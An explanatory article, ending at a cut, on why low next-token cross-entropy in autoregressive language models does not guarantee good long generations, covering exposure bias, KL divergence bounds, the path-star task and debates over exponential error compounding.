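# Why low next-token loss does not guarantee good generation over long rollouts

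## What is the difference between predicting the next token and generating a text?

A language model assigns probabilities to text. The large models behind chatbots and coding assistants are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the tokens before it. Developers train these models mostly to predict the next token of existing text. People then use them for a different task, generating a whole answer or program, in which software feeds the model's own output back in as input for hundreds or thousands of steps. A model can predict well and still go wrong when it generates, and researchers have disagreed since about 2015 over why this happens and how much it matters.

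### Probability, loss and divergence

An identity from probability theory, the chain rule, connects the two tasks. The probability of a whole sequence equals the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The tokens before position t are the prefix. The formula is exact, and it holds for the true distribution of human text as well as for any model. So a program that outputs a next-token distribution for every possible prefix defines a distribution over entire texts. To sample a text, the program draws a token from the next-token distribution, appends it to the prefix, and repeats.

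In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate next-token prediction with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of only four words. Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the real text continues with "all", the model's loss at that position is −ln 0.44, or 0.82 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If it continues with "that", the loss is 2.53 nats. Cross-entropy, also known as log loss, is the average of this loss over all positions in a body of real text.

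Calculating the other basic quantities also requires the true probabilities, which the textbook example leaves out. Suppose they are as follows.

| Next word | True probability (assumed) | Model's probability | Loss if this word comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| the | 0.30 | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| your | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| that | 0.05 | 0.08 | 2.53 |

Weighting the losses by the true probabilities gives a cross-entropy of 1.154 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of that, 3.17, which one can read as the number of equally likely options that would be as hard to predict. (Perplexities are comparable only between models that cut text into tokens in the same way, as Jurafsky and Martin warn.) A perfect model, one whose probabilities equalled the true ones, would still have a loss of 1.142 nats, because the next word really is uncertain. This floor is the entropy of the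 true distribution. What remains, 0.012 nats, is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence from data to model, the expected log ratio between the true probability and the model's:

$$\text{cross-entropy}(P, Q) = \text{entropy}(P) + D(P \,\|\, Q), \qquad D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here P is the true distribution and Q is the model's. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. It is also asymmetric, because it averages over text drawn from P. Swapping P and Q gives a different quantity, which averages over text drawn from Q.

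In this example, the model's divergence from the true distribution makes up about one per cent of its loss. Nobody knows the exact entropy of natural language, so a developer can measure a model's loss on real text directly but cannot tell how much of that loss is divergence.

### Real prefixes and generated prefixes

At each position in a training text, the model predicts a distribution over the next token. Training records the loss on the real next token and continues with that token in place, whatever the model would have produced. This is called teacher forcing, and it follows from the goal of giving real text the highest possible probability. The chapter *Sequence Modeling* in *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville shows this for two steps. The log probability of a pair is the log probability of its first element plus that of its second *given the first*, and that first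 element comes from the training set. Teacher forcing is also efficient. Because the text supplies every prefix in advance, no step has to wait for the model's previous output, and a transformer (the network type behind current models) can process all the positions of a training text at once.

Validation normally also tests the model on real prefixes, taken from text held back from training.

In a rollout, the model starts from a prompt and then takes its own outputs as input, instead of real text, until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The number of steps is called the horizon. The table shows both regimes for the sentence "I took a long walk", which comes from *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015). The mistake in the rollout is invented.

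| Step | Teacher forcing: prefix | Real token to score | Rollout: prefix | Token drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I took | a | I took | a |
| 2 | I took a | long | I took a | walk |
| 3 | I took a long | walk | I took a walk | walk |
| 4 | I took a long walk | (end) | I took a walk walk | ? |

The prefixes differ after step 2. Under teacher forcing, the loss at step 2 depends on the probability the model gave "long", and step 3 starts from "I took a long" even if the model strongly favoured "walk". In the rollout, "walk" stays in the prefix. This difference is not yet an error, since "I took a walk" is good English and a rollout doesn't have to reproduce any particular text. The trouble starts at step 3, where the sampler happens to draw an unlikely second "walk". The resulting prefix at step 4 almost never appears in real text, so training has done little to determine what the model outputs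 after it. The model may put a full stop there and continue sensibly, or it may write "walk" a third time.

This is an example of distribution shift, in which the inputs a system meets in use follow a different distribution from its training inputs. A language model's inputs are prefixes, which follow P in training and Q in a rollout. Ranzato and colleagues introduced the term exposure bias for this case, in which training exposes a model only to real data and never to its own predictions. The term now covers both the mismatch and the damage it does. The distinction matters because any imperfect model has the mismatch, but it takes experiments to find out whether and how much that harms the text it generates.

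*Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) provides direct evidence of the mismatch inside a network. It compares the hidden states (the internal activations) of a speech-generating network under teacher forcing and during free generation. In a two-dimensional plot, the states from step 500 of free generation lay in a clearly different region from those under teacher forcing. The plot shows that the network had entered unfamiliar states, but it doesn't measure the effect on output quality.

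The extra error a model makes when continuing its own text is easier to measure in distillation, where developers train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" model. The teacher's full probabilities are available, so developers can compute the student's divergence from the teacher at any prefix, including prefixes that no human wrote. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) did this for models that handle images and text, using 1,000 held-out examples with responses longer than 100 tokens. It summed the divergence step by step, once along real prefixes and once along the student's own, and the gap between the sums widened with length. *DistillLens* (2026) similarly subtracts the error the student would have accumulated on prefixes drawn from the teacher from its total error in free generation. A widening gap shows that the student does worse on its own prefixes than on real ones,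 but it doesn't by itself show that later steps are worse than earlier ones, because the gap between running totals grows even if every step adds the same small excess.

Papers disagree about how much damage the mismatch does. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes it as a covariate shift (a shift in the distribution of inputs) and claims that, in regions without support from the training data, a model's behaviour inevitably degenerates into hallucination. "Inevitably" seems too strong for the evidence. *S²LMR* (2026) trained a retriever, a system that picks out relevant passages of a long document in several hops, each depending on the passages already picked. At the context length used in training, training on correct earlier picks did about as well as training on the system's own noisier ones (within 0.04 on an exact-match score), and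 it held up better as contexts grew. The paper's explanation is that the right passage usually scored well above the others, so a slightly wrong history rarely changed the choice. A few hops are far fewer steps than a thousand tokens, but the result shows that a mismatch can do little harm.

### Derailment, and a confusion over loops

The effect of an error in a rollout depends mostly on what follows it. Recovery is a return to data-like or correct output, such as a full stop after "I took a walk walk". Derailment is entering a state from which the continuations stay unlike the data, or wrong, for many steps. The hazard at a given step is the probability that a first error, or derailment, happens there, given that none has happened before. A model with a low hazard and good recovery can run for a very long time, but if recovery is poor, a single error may spoil everything after it.

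Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, gave an early description of derailment, in which a model that has generated an unlikely prefix typically has a hard time recovering and goes on to output a seemingly random string of symbols. *The Difficulties of Text Generation using Autoregressive Language Models*, an overview from the period of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), relayed a user's report that long samples would fall off a "quality cliff" and suddenly become ungrammatical and full of typos. The overview acknowledges that this evidence was anecdotal, and GPT-2 is many generations old, but the report still illustrates derailment fairly well.

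Some sources call a rollout "open-loop" sampling, while others call it "closed-loop". The *Deep Learning* chapter uses "open-loop" to mean that nothing outside the system corrects the text by comparing it with the world or a reference. Control engineers, however, call a system closed-loop when its output returns to its input, as happens in a rollout. Lamb and colleagues follow this second usage, calling free generation "closed loop" and teacher forcing "open loop".

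### From recurrent networks to current models

The term teacher forcing goes back to Williams and Zipser (1989), in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*, though the practice was already common by then. Recurrent networks carry an internal state from each step to the next. Researchers on sequential decisions met the mismatch between training and use before it became a topic in text generation, notably in imitation learning, where a system learns to act by copying an expert. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) gave the account that caught on for recurrent text generators, in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They argued that early mistakes can grow quickly because they take the model into parts of its state space that it never visited in training. Their remedy, scheduled sampling, mixes the model's own tokens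 into the training prefixes. Ranzato and colleagues named the problem exposure bias a few months later. Huszár soon objected to both the remedy and the diagnosis, blaming the choice of likelihood as the training objective, and the disagreement has not been fully settled.

Much of the training is still the same, although the networks have changed since then. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages for current models: pretraining on huge amounts of text, instruction tuning on examples of requests with good responses, and alignment to human preferences. The first two use cross-entropy with teacher forcing. Alignment uses reinforcement learning, which scores text the model itself has generated, or other reward-based methods. So the claim that a model never trains on its own output was accurate for most systems in 2015 but no longer holds for many of the models people use.

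### What a small divergence leaves open

A model with exactly zero divergence would have no gap between the two regimes. To see why, split the divergence over whole sequences into steps, as Huszár does for sequences of two symbols:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t} \sim P}\Big[ D\big(P(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big) \Big]$$

Each term is the divergence at step t, averaged over real prefixes. No term can be negative, so if the sum is zero then every term is zero, and the model agrees with the data after every prefix that real text can contain. Its first token then follows the true distribution. That makes the resulting prefix a possible real prefix, so the second token follows the true distribution too, and so on to the end. The rollout never reaches an unfamiliar prefix. *ACtuAL* (2017) makes the same point and adds the catch, which is that a model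 with imperfect predictions may drift into a regime it never met in training and fail to return. (The argument assumes plain sampling. Always taking the most probable token would give unnatural text even from a perfect model.)

Real models don't reach zero divergence, because their data are finite and they may be misspecified, meaning that no setting of their parameters reproduces the true distribution. Two models with the same small divergence can generate text of very different quality. In the four-word example, the divergence of 0.012 nats came from slightly wrong odds among four acceptable words, which no reader would notice. A model that matches the true distribution except that it puts 1.2 per cent of its probability on nonsense tokens has a divergence of −ln 0.988, which is also 0.012 nats. At that rate, a rollout of 1,000 tokens would contain about twelve nonsense tokens, and the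 formula above gives almost no weight to what the model does after the first of them.

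## How can a model with low loss still generate badly?

Cross-entropy depends only on the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens of real text. Putting some probability on nonsense raises the loss only slightly, by leaving less for the real tokens. The loss is also an average per token, whereas a rollout succeeds or fails as a whole. Small divergences can add up over a long text, and a bad prediction for one decisive token can have little effect on an average that includes hundreds of easy ones.

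### The low price of stray probability

Take a perfect model P and mix it with a source of noise N, so that a fraction λ of the generated texts are noise:

$$Q(x) = (1-\lambda)\,P(x) + \lambda\,N(x)$$

The noise term can't be negative, so Q(x) is at least (1−λ)P(x) for every text x. It follows that

$$-\ln Q(x) \;\le\; -\ln P(x) - \ln(1-\lambda)$$

Averaging both sides over real text shows that the mixture's loss is at most the lowest possible loss plus −ln(1−λ). The noise therefore adds at most −ln(1−λ) nats of loss per text, however long the text is.

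*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015), following an earlier argument by van den Oord and Dambre, mixes a good model with noise and gives the noise a weight λ of 0.99. Ninety-nine per cent of the samples are then noise, but the loss rises by at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Over a text of 1,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0046 nats per token, which would raise a perplexity of 20 to about 20.1. The paper is about images, where the losses of two models on a single small picture can differ by thousands of nats.

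The mixture's extra loss falls almost entirely on the first two tokens. Suppose the noise draws uniformly from 50,000 tokens, while a typical real token has a probability of about 0.05 under the perfect model. Each real token in the prefix is then about 2,500 times as likely under the perfect model as under the noise. The odds in favour of the perfect model start at 1 to 99, rise to about 25 to 1 after one real token, and exceed 60,000 to 1 after two. Under teacher forcing, the mixture is therefore an almost perfect predictor from the third token on. In a rollout from an empty prefix, the first token is usually noise, which makes noise even more likely at the next step, and the rest of the text is noise too.

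A prompt of a few real words would fix this model's output, because the prompt already identifies the good component. Theis and colleagues make the same point about filling in missing pixels, where the visible part of the image identifies the component. The example therefore proves that a model with low loss can produce bad samples, but it doesn't explain well how a chatbot goes wrong after a sensible start. That requires a fault that can occur at any step.

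Suppose a model is perfect except that at every step it puts 0.001 of its probability on a token that derails it. This adds −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats, to the loss per token. If derailment is permanent, 37% of rollouts (0.999 to the power 1,000) survive 1,000 steps. Fewer than 1% survive 5,000 steps, though the loss per token is the same. Critics of this calculation dispute its assumptions that the chance of derailing is constant and that the model never recovers. If the model recovered immediately, the same loss would mean an average of one odd token per thousand and no further harm.

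### Small divergences add up

By the chain rule, an average divergence of ε nats per token adds up to εT over a text of T tokens. Pinsker's inequality turns this total into a statement about what the model generates:

$$\big|P(A) - Q(A)\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D(P \,\|\, Q)} \;=\; \sqrt{\varepsilon T/2}$$

Here A can be any set of texts, such as all texts that contain a nonsense word or all programs that compile. The left side is the gap between how often real text falls in A and how often a rollout does. The table below gives the numbers for 1,000 tokens. Its last column assumes that the model is perfect except for stray tokens, which account for all of the divergence.

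| ε, nats per token | Total divergence, εT | Largest possible gap (Pinsker) | Rollouts with a stray token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.71 | 63% |
| 0.01 | 10 | no limit | over 99.99% |

With ε at 0.0001, for example, a flaw present in 2% of real texts can appear in at most 24% of rollouts. This guarantee holds without measuring the model on its own prefixes. When the total divergence is small, the model rarely writes a prefix that real text would not contain, so its behaviour after such prefixes hardly matters. Once εT passes 2, Pinsker's bound exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. (The Bretagnolle–Huber bound always stays below 1, but at 10 nats it allows a gap of 0.99998, which is no more useful in practice.) Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) run into the same limit when they bound the entropy of generated text in *Calibration,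 Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*.

There is no general reason to expect per-token divergence to shrink enough on longer texts to keep the total small. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) constructs a family of models with one adjustable parameter and fits it to n texts of T tokens. Whatever the fitting method, there is a data distribution in the family for which the total divergence is at least T/(4n) with a probability of at least one quarter. In the paper's experiments with models trained on a graph-reasoning task at three lengths, the total divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to length.

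A large total doesn't prove that the text is bad, either. In the four-word example, slightly wrong odds account for 0.012 nats, which would add up to 12 nats if the same mistake recurred 1,000 times. Someone counting words could then almost always tell the model's text from the real source's, because "all" would appear too rarely, but an ordinary reader would notice nothing. Once the total exceeds a few nats, the loss alone can't show whether the rollout is good or bad.

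### One decisive token among easy ones

So far the model has been nearly right at every step, but its average loss can also be low when it is completely wrong at one step that matters. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a path-finding task where this can happen. The task uses a path-star graph, in which several separate paths run outward from one start node. The prompt lists the graph's edges in random order and names the start node and a goal node at the end of one path. The model has to write out the path between them.

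*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) gives a small example in which three paths leave node 4. One runs through 5 and 10 to 6, another through 8 and 2 to 7, and the last through 9 and 1 to 3. The prompt shows only the nine edges, shuffled. If the goal is 7, the answer is the path 4, 8, 2, 7. Under teacher forcing, some of these four predictions are much harder than others.

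| Token to predict | Answer so far (real) | What is enough to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | (nothing) | Copy the start node from the prompt |
| 8 | 4 | Work out which of 8, 5 and 9 leads to 7 |
| 2 | 4, 8 | Look up the edge that leaves 8 |
| 7 | 4, 8, 2 | Look up the edge that leaves 2 |

The second token is easy to find by working backwards from the goal: 7 comes from 2, 2 from 8, and 8 from 4. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing discourages a model from learning this. Given the correct previous node, the model can predict every later token by looking up the next edge. They call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, it learns nothing more from those tokens about tracing a whole path. Only the second token still requires that, and it gives very poor feedback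 because a chain of several lookups produces the right node only if every lookup is correct.

They trained three models, including GPT-2 Large, on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. With five nodes to a path, GPT-2 Large found the right path 48.9% of the time when there were two paths, 19.4% when there were five and 10.3% when there were ten. Picking a path at random does as well. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models followed its path to the end at least 95% of the time, wherever it led. (The exception was graphs with twenty paths, which the models struggled to fit even in training.)

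Such a failure would barely raise the average loss. A model that splits its probability evenly between two possible first nodes, and is certain of everything else, gets half of its answers wrong. On paths of 20 nodes, its loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on the first token and zero on the others, which averages 0.035 nats per token.

Here the model has not learned the right next-token distribution, which is a different fault from an accumulation of errors. Accumulating errors would make accuracy fall along the path, but when Bachmann and Nagarajan gave a small transformer the correct first node, it was still almost always right on paths of 40 nodes. The mistake comes at the first real choice, when the prefix contains no earlier error. Frydenlund tested models on real prefixes throughout, which removes any mismatch between training and use, and none of the 11 training runs at each graph size learned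 the original task.

Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no program that checks the model's output and backtracks could recover a plan from it. That seems too strong for this task. If the model spreads its guesses over the possible first nodes, a checker that rejects paths ending at the wrong node would succeed after a few tries. But the checker would then be choosing the right path, which the model failed to learn to do.

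The networks can do the task. When Bachmann and Nagarajan had GPT-2 Large write the path from goal to start, its accuracy rose above 99%. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reproduced the failure on two-path graphs, where accuracy under next-token training stayed at 50% however much data they used. Training the model to predict two tokens ahead instead of one raised accuracy to 100%. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) kept the usual architecture and teacher forcing but inserted later nodes of the path before the first choice in some training answers. Accuracy on short graphs with 2, 5 and 20 paths rose from 50%, 20% and 5% to 100% on all three. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the failure to optimisation under the next-token objective.

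The shortcut probably explains only part of the difficulty, and it may not be the main cause. Frydenlund found that a model asked for only the first node, with no later tokens on which to use the shortcut, fails just as badly. In a second paper, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025), small changes such as training on graphs of mixed sizes made the task learnable with ordinary next-token training, even where the shortcut remained available. Frydenlund's explanation is that the original task has no simpler subtasks that a model could learn first and build into the full search. The fixes worked only on small graphs, though. Huang and colleagues tried binary trees, which branch at every step, so that looking up an edge is never enough. Models trained on next-token prediction began to learn this task, but in most settings they still did worse than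 models trained to predict further ahead.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same thing happens in stories, where a writer must decide on the resolution before writing the conflict. They have not tested this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. Frydenlund thinks the path-star task is too fragile to support the conjecture. The path-star results establish that a model can have low average loss and still fail at the decisive token, but they give little evidence of how often this happens in the text people ask models to write.

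Averaging can also hide a wrong token at the end of a sequence. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero et al., 2026) studies how transformers copy strings of bits. Its proof covers a broad class of transformers that always output the most probable bit. If such a model copies some endlessly extendable string with complete certainty, there are other strings that it copies wrongly even though its average loss on them tends to zero as they grow. The experiments compared a string of 0s with an otherwise identical string ending in 1. As the strings got longer, the probability of the final 1 collapsed in both a small transformer and Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, yet the average losses on the two strings drew together. A final bit with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 nats to the total loss, but only 0.0046 nats per token when averaged over a string of 1,000.

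### Covering the data and avoiding nonsense

A low loss does guarantee that the model gives a fair amount of probability to most real text. Chen and colleagues call this coverage. They show that the share of real texts to which a model gives less than 1/N of their true probability is at most

$$\frac{D(P \,\|\, Q)}{\ln N - 1}$$

for N above e. With a total divergence of 1 nat and N at 1,000, the limit is 17%. Coverage is valuable when a user can draw many answers and has a reliable way to pick the best. The noise mixture is hopeless for a single draw, but among 300 draws the chance of at least one from the perfect component is 95%.

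The divergence in this formula is again the total for the text, so the guarantee weakens with length. If the divergence is 10 nats, N has to exceed about 60,000 before the formula guarantees anything. Coverage may be better in practice. In the graph-reasoning experiments of Chen and colleagues, coverage at the end of training did not depend on length, even though the total divergence grew. Assuming some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the data exactly, they also prove that training on likelihood can achieve good coverage well before the divergence is small.

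The forward KL divergence, D(P‖Q), averages over real text, so it measures how well the model covers what people write. It is infinite if the model gives zero probability to any real text. The reverse KL divergence, D(Q‖P), averages over the model's output, so it measures how plausible that output is. It is infinite if the model can produce something that real text never contains. In the four-word example, a model that keeps the true odds but moves 1% of its probability to nonsense has a forward divergence of 0.01 nats and an infinite reverse divergence. A model that always answers "all" has an infinite forward divergence but a reverse divergence of only 0.69 nats.

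When a model cannot match the data distribution exactly, the direction of the divergence used in training affects what it learns. Theis and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a single bell curve to data in several clusters. Minimising the forward divergence stretches the curve over all the clusters and the empty space between them, so many of its samples resemble no data point. Minimising either of two measures that put less weight on covering all the data places the curve on one cluster and ignores the rest. This trade-off is why Huszár argues that likelihood is the wrong objective for a generator.

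Reversing the objective entirely would not help much. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *MIXCE* that a model trained only on reverse cross-entropy, which scores its output by how probable that output is as human text, would end up giving the single most likely text for each prompt. They therefore mix forward and reverse cross-entropy. Reverse cross-entropy is also hard to compute, because it requires the true probability of texts the model has just written, most of which appear in no corpus, while forward cross-entropy requires only samples of human text.

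## Do errors have to compound exponentially with length?

The survival figure in the last section, 0.999 to the power 1,000, is a case of an argument that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made popular. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a lecture at Harvard, let e be the probability that any one token takes the output outside the set of correct answers. An answer of T tokens is then fully correct with probability

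$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^T$$

The slides conclude that autoregressive models are "doomed" and cannot be fixed without a major redesign. LeCun was still presenting the formula in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

The formula needs three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent of each other, and nothing later in the text can undo an error. In a 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun conceded that independence is "a very strong assumption". Fridman asked whether the truth might pull a model back, since it is well represented in the training data. LeCun replied that fine-tuning covers the questions most people ask, but the set of possible prompts is vastly larger. That is a reason to expect a high error rate on unusual prompts, but it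 doesn't address whether a model recovers after an error.

Independence matters less than it seems to. Write h_t for the hazard of a first error at step t. By the chain rule,

$$P(\text{no error in } T \text{ steps}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1-h_t)$$

however the errors depend on each other. If the hazard never falls below e, the product is at most (1−e)^T. So in its strongest version the argument needs only a floor under the hazard and errors that are permanent. To escape the conclusion, one has to show that the hazard falls towards zero as the text goes on, or that models can repair their errors.

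### What small gains in accuracy buy

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to make an optimistic point. Let p be the accuracy of a single step and s the success rate a user wants. The longest task that meets this target has a length H for which p^H = s. Taking logarithms gives

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At 50% success and 99% step accuracy, H is −0.693 divided by −0.01005, or 69 steps.

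| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon ten times as long. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that the length of software tasks that leading models complete half the time was doubling about every seven months. Under the formula, doubling the horizon from 69 steps requires raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.5%, and doubling it again requires only 99.75%. Task length can therefore grow steadily and exponentially while gains on short benchmarks get smaller.

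A commenter quoted in the forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* had used the same arithmetic to complain that halving the error rate, a great achievement, "merely doubles" the length of coherent text. Whether that is discouraging depends on how often developers can halve the error rate, which the formula doesn't predict. The table also shows that requiring 99% success instead of 50% cuts the horizon to about a seventieth.

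Sinha and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration. Their own experiments found that step accuracy falls as a task goes on.

### Hazards that rise or fall

For small hazards, the probability of no error is close to exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T)), so it depends on how fast this sum grows with length. A constant hazard gives exponential decay. If the hazard falls as c/t, the sum grows logarithmically and the probability decays only as a power of length, T^(−c). If the sum converges, the probability levels off above zero, and a very long text is only slightly more likely to contain an error than a moderately long one.

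Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that real text is closer to these gentler cases. They divide its n tokens into k key tokens, which depend on distant context or on knowledge of the world, and the rest, which grammar and nearby words largely determine:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

If the error rate on non-key tokens (e_non) goes to zero as context accumulates, and the number of key tokens (k) grows more slowly than the text's length (n), the probability that the whole text is correct decays more slowly than exponentially. With a 1% error rate on key tokens, and ignoring errors on the others, a text with √n key tokens would be correct 73% of the time at 1,000 tokens and 37% at 10,000.

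I don't think their evidence supports the step about k, however.

The paper cites a measurement that about 9% of tokens depend on distant context. That is a fixed share of the text, so k grows in proportion to n. At 9%, the model gives a 40% probability of a correct output at 1,000 tokens and about 0.01% at 10,000, which is still exponential decay, but at a slower rate. The paper acknowledges that nobody has measured k and the two error rates on the same benchmark, so its decay curves are conjectures.

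Data on AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, point to a falling hazard. The philosopher Toby Ord had proposed that agents have a constant hazard, but withdrew the proposal in February 2026. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* cites a reanalysis of METR's results that fitted a Weibull curve, in which success at length t is 0.5 to the power (t/H)^k. H is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and k (unrelated to the count of key tokens) is 1 if the hazard is constant. The fitted k was about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans. At ten times H, a k of 0.6 gives 6% success, compared with 0.1% under a constant hazard. At a tenth of H, it gives 84% instead of 93%, so agents do worse on short tasks than the constant-hazard model implies.

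This fit compares different tasks, and a task's length is the time a person needs to complete it. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would show a falling hazard even if the hazard within each task were constant, because agents fail the hard ones early. The fit therefore counts against a single exponential curve for the whole collection, but it doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task.

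The error rate could also rise. The appendix to *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which earlier errors stay in the context and make later ones more likely. The failure probability at step t is roughly q(1+c)^(t−1), where q is the error rate in a clean context and c is the strength of the effect. With invented values of 0.1% for q and 0.002 for c, the probability reaches 0.7% by step 1,000. The paper doesn't fit either parameter to data. The effect makes recovery harder after the first error, but it can't change the chance of a flawless rollout, because the context contains no errors before that point.

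### What recovery changes

One commenter on the forum post thought that models that reason in text before they answer refute LeCun's argument. Such a model can write a wrong result and then correct it, so the probability of being wrong can go down as the text gets longer. Another commenter accepted this for factual errors but defended a different claim, that generated text becomes exponentially less probable than human text under the true distribution. That claim isn't generally true. In the four-word example, a model that always answers "all" produces text with a loss of 0.69 nats per word under the true distribution, whereas real text averages 1.142. This useless output is therefore more probable than typical human text.

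A chain with two states shows what recovery does. At each step, a rollout that is on track leaves the track with probability e, and one that is off track returns with probability r. If a_t is the probability of being on track at step t, then

$$a_{t+1} = (1-e)\,a_t + r\,(1-a_t)$$

The probability settles at r/(e+r), the value at which a_{t+1} equals a_t. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, this is 0.91, and if the rollout starts on track, the probability gets within 0.001 of that level in about 40 steps. The table keeps e at 0.01 and varies r.

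| Chance of returning, per step | On track at step 1,000 | Never off track in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.00004 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.00004 |
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.00004 |
| 0 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |

In the first row, a rollout of 1,000 steps leaves the track about nine times and stays off for ten steps on average each time. Almost no rollout is flawless, yet at any late step about nine in ten are on track. The middle column is the relevant one if only the final state has to be right. If every step has to be right, the relevant one is the last column, which is what LeCun's formula gives. The two columns agree only when recovery is impossible.

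The chain is also a simplification, because it assumes that a rollout's chance of returning, r, doesn't depend on how long it has been off track, and that the hazard is the same after a return as before. If errors in the context make further errors more likely, r will fall the longer a rollout stays off track, and the true share of time on track will be lower than the chain predicts.

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026), a blog post from May, proposes an experiment to settle whether errors compound exponentially with length. Miranda accepts the algebra, which implies that the chance of success halves about every 70 tokens at a 1% error rate and every 700 at 0.1%, and asks whether its assumptions hold for systems in use. The experiment would measure success at different lengths for models paired with a verifier, such as the proof checker Lean,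 and test whether the exponential formula or a two-state chain with recovery fits the data better. The post reports no results. A better fit for the chain would show that a model with a verifier doesn't follow the exponential formula, but it wouldn't show how well the model recovers without one.

### A bound that separates model error from drift

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, July 2026) states the pessimistic argument more carefully. An output is acceptable if it stays within some distance, the tolerance, of a reference answer. Model error is the probability that the next token puts the output outside the tolerance. Drift is the distance the output has already moved from the reference. Once small deviations have used up most of the tolerance, a rollout can fail on a token that would have been harmless at the start.

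The main assumptions are these:

- Extending two texts never brings them closer together, so later tokens cannot undo an error.
- The distance from a new deviation adds to the distance from earlier ones.
- As long as the output is acceptable, the next token has a probability of at least e of exceeding the whole tolerance by itself, even after a correct prefix.

(The paper also assumes that the true next-token distribution changes gradually as the prefix changes.) At each step, the chance of remaining acceptable is then at most 1−e, minus any extra risk from drift. Since 1−e is at most exp(−e), multiplying over T steps gives

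$$P(\text{acceptable}) \le \exp(-eT)$$

The derivation is stronger than LeCun's because it doesn't assume that errors are independent. But it does assume that the hazard has a lower bound above zero and that the model never recovers from an error. These are the two points in dispute, so the derivation can't count as evidence for either.

Majumdar tightens the bound with a factor for accumulated drift, but the tighter bound is wrong in a simple case. If each token independently has a 0.01 probability of error and every error is fatal, a 1,000-token output succeeds with probability 0.00004, but the formula gives an upper bound of about 0.0000003. The exponent seems to be missing a factor of one half. The simpler bound above is unaffected.

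Comparing output with a single reference answer can also count good text as failure. Suppose the reference word and a perfect model's word are both drawn from the distribution in the four-word example. They match only 36.5% of the time, and ten such pairs in a row all match about once in 24,000 tries. The paper allows for this by letting the distance ignore differences that don't change the meaning. But in open-ended writing, two good answers often differ in meaning, so an exponential fall in agreement with one of them doesn't show that the model has derailed.

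The paper also argues that code withstands errors better than poetry, because a token of code depends mostly on its neighbours while a word in a poem may depend on the whole poem. Its theorem doesn't establish this difference. It shows that the drift factor shrinks no faster than exponentially for code, which is true of every task, and at least exponentially fast for poetry, so the same exponential curve can satisfy both bounds. A more convincing difference is that compilers and tests can catch errors in code while there is still time to fix them, whereas nobody can tell from the first half of a poem whether its ending will work.

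### Tasks with and without a way back

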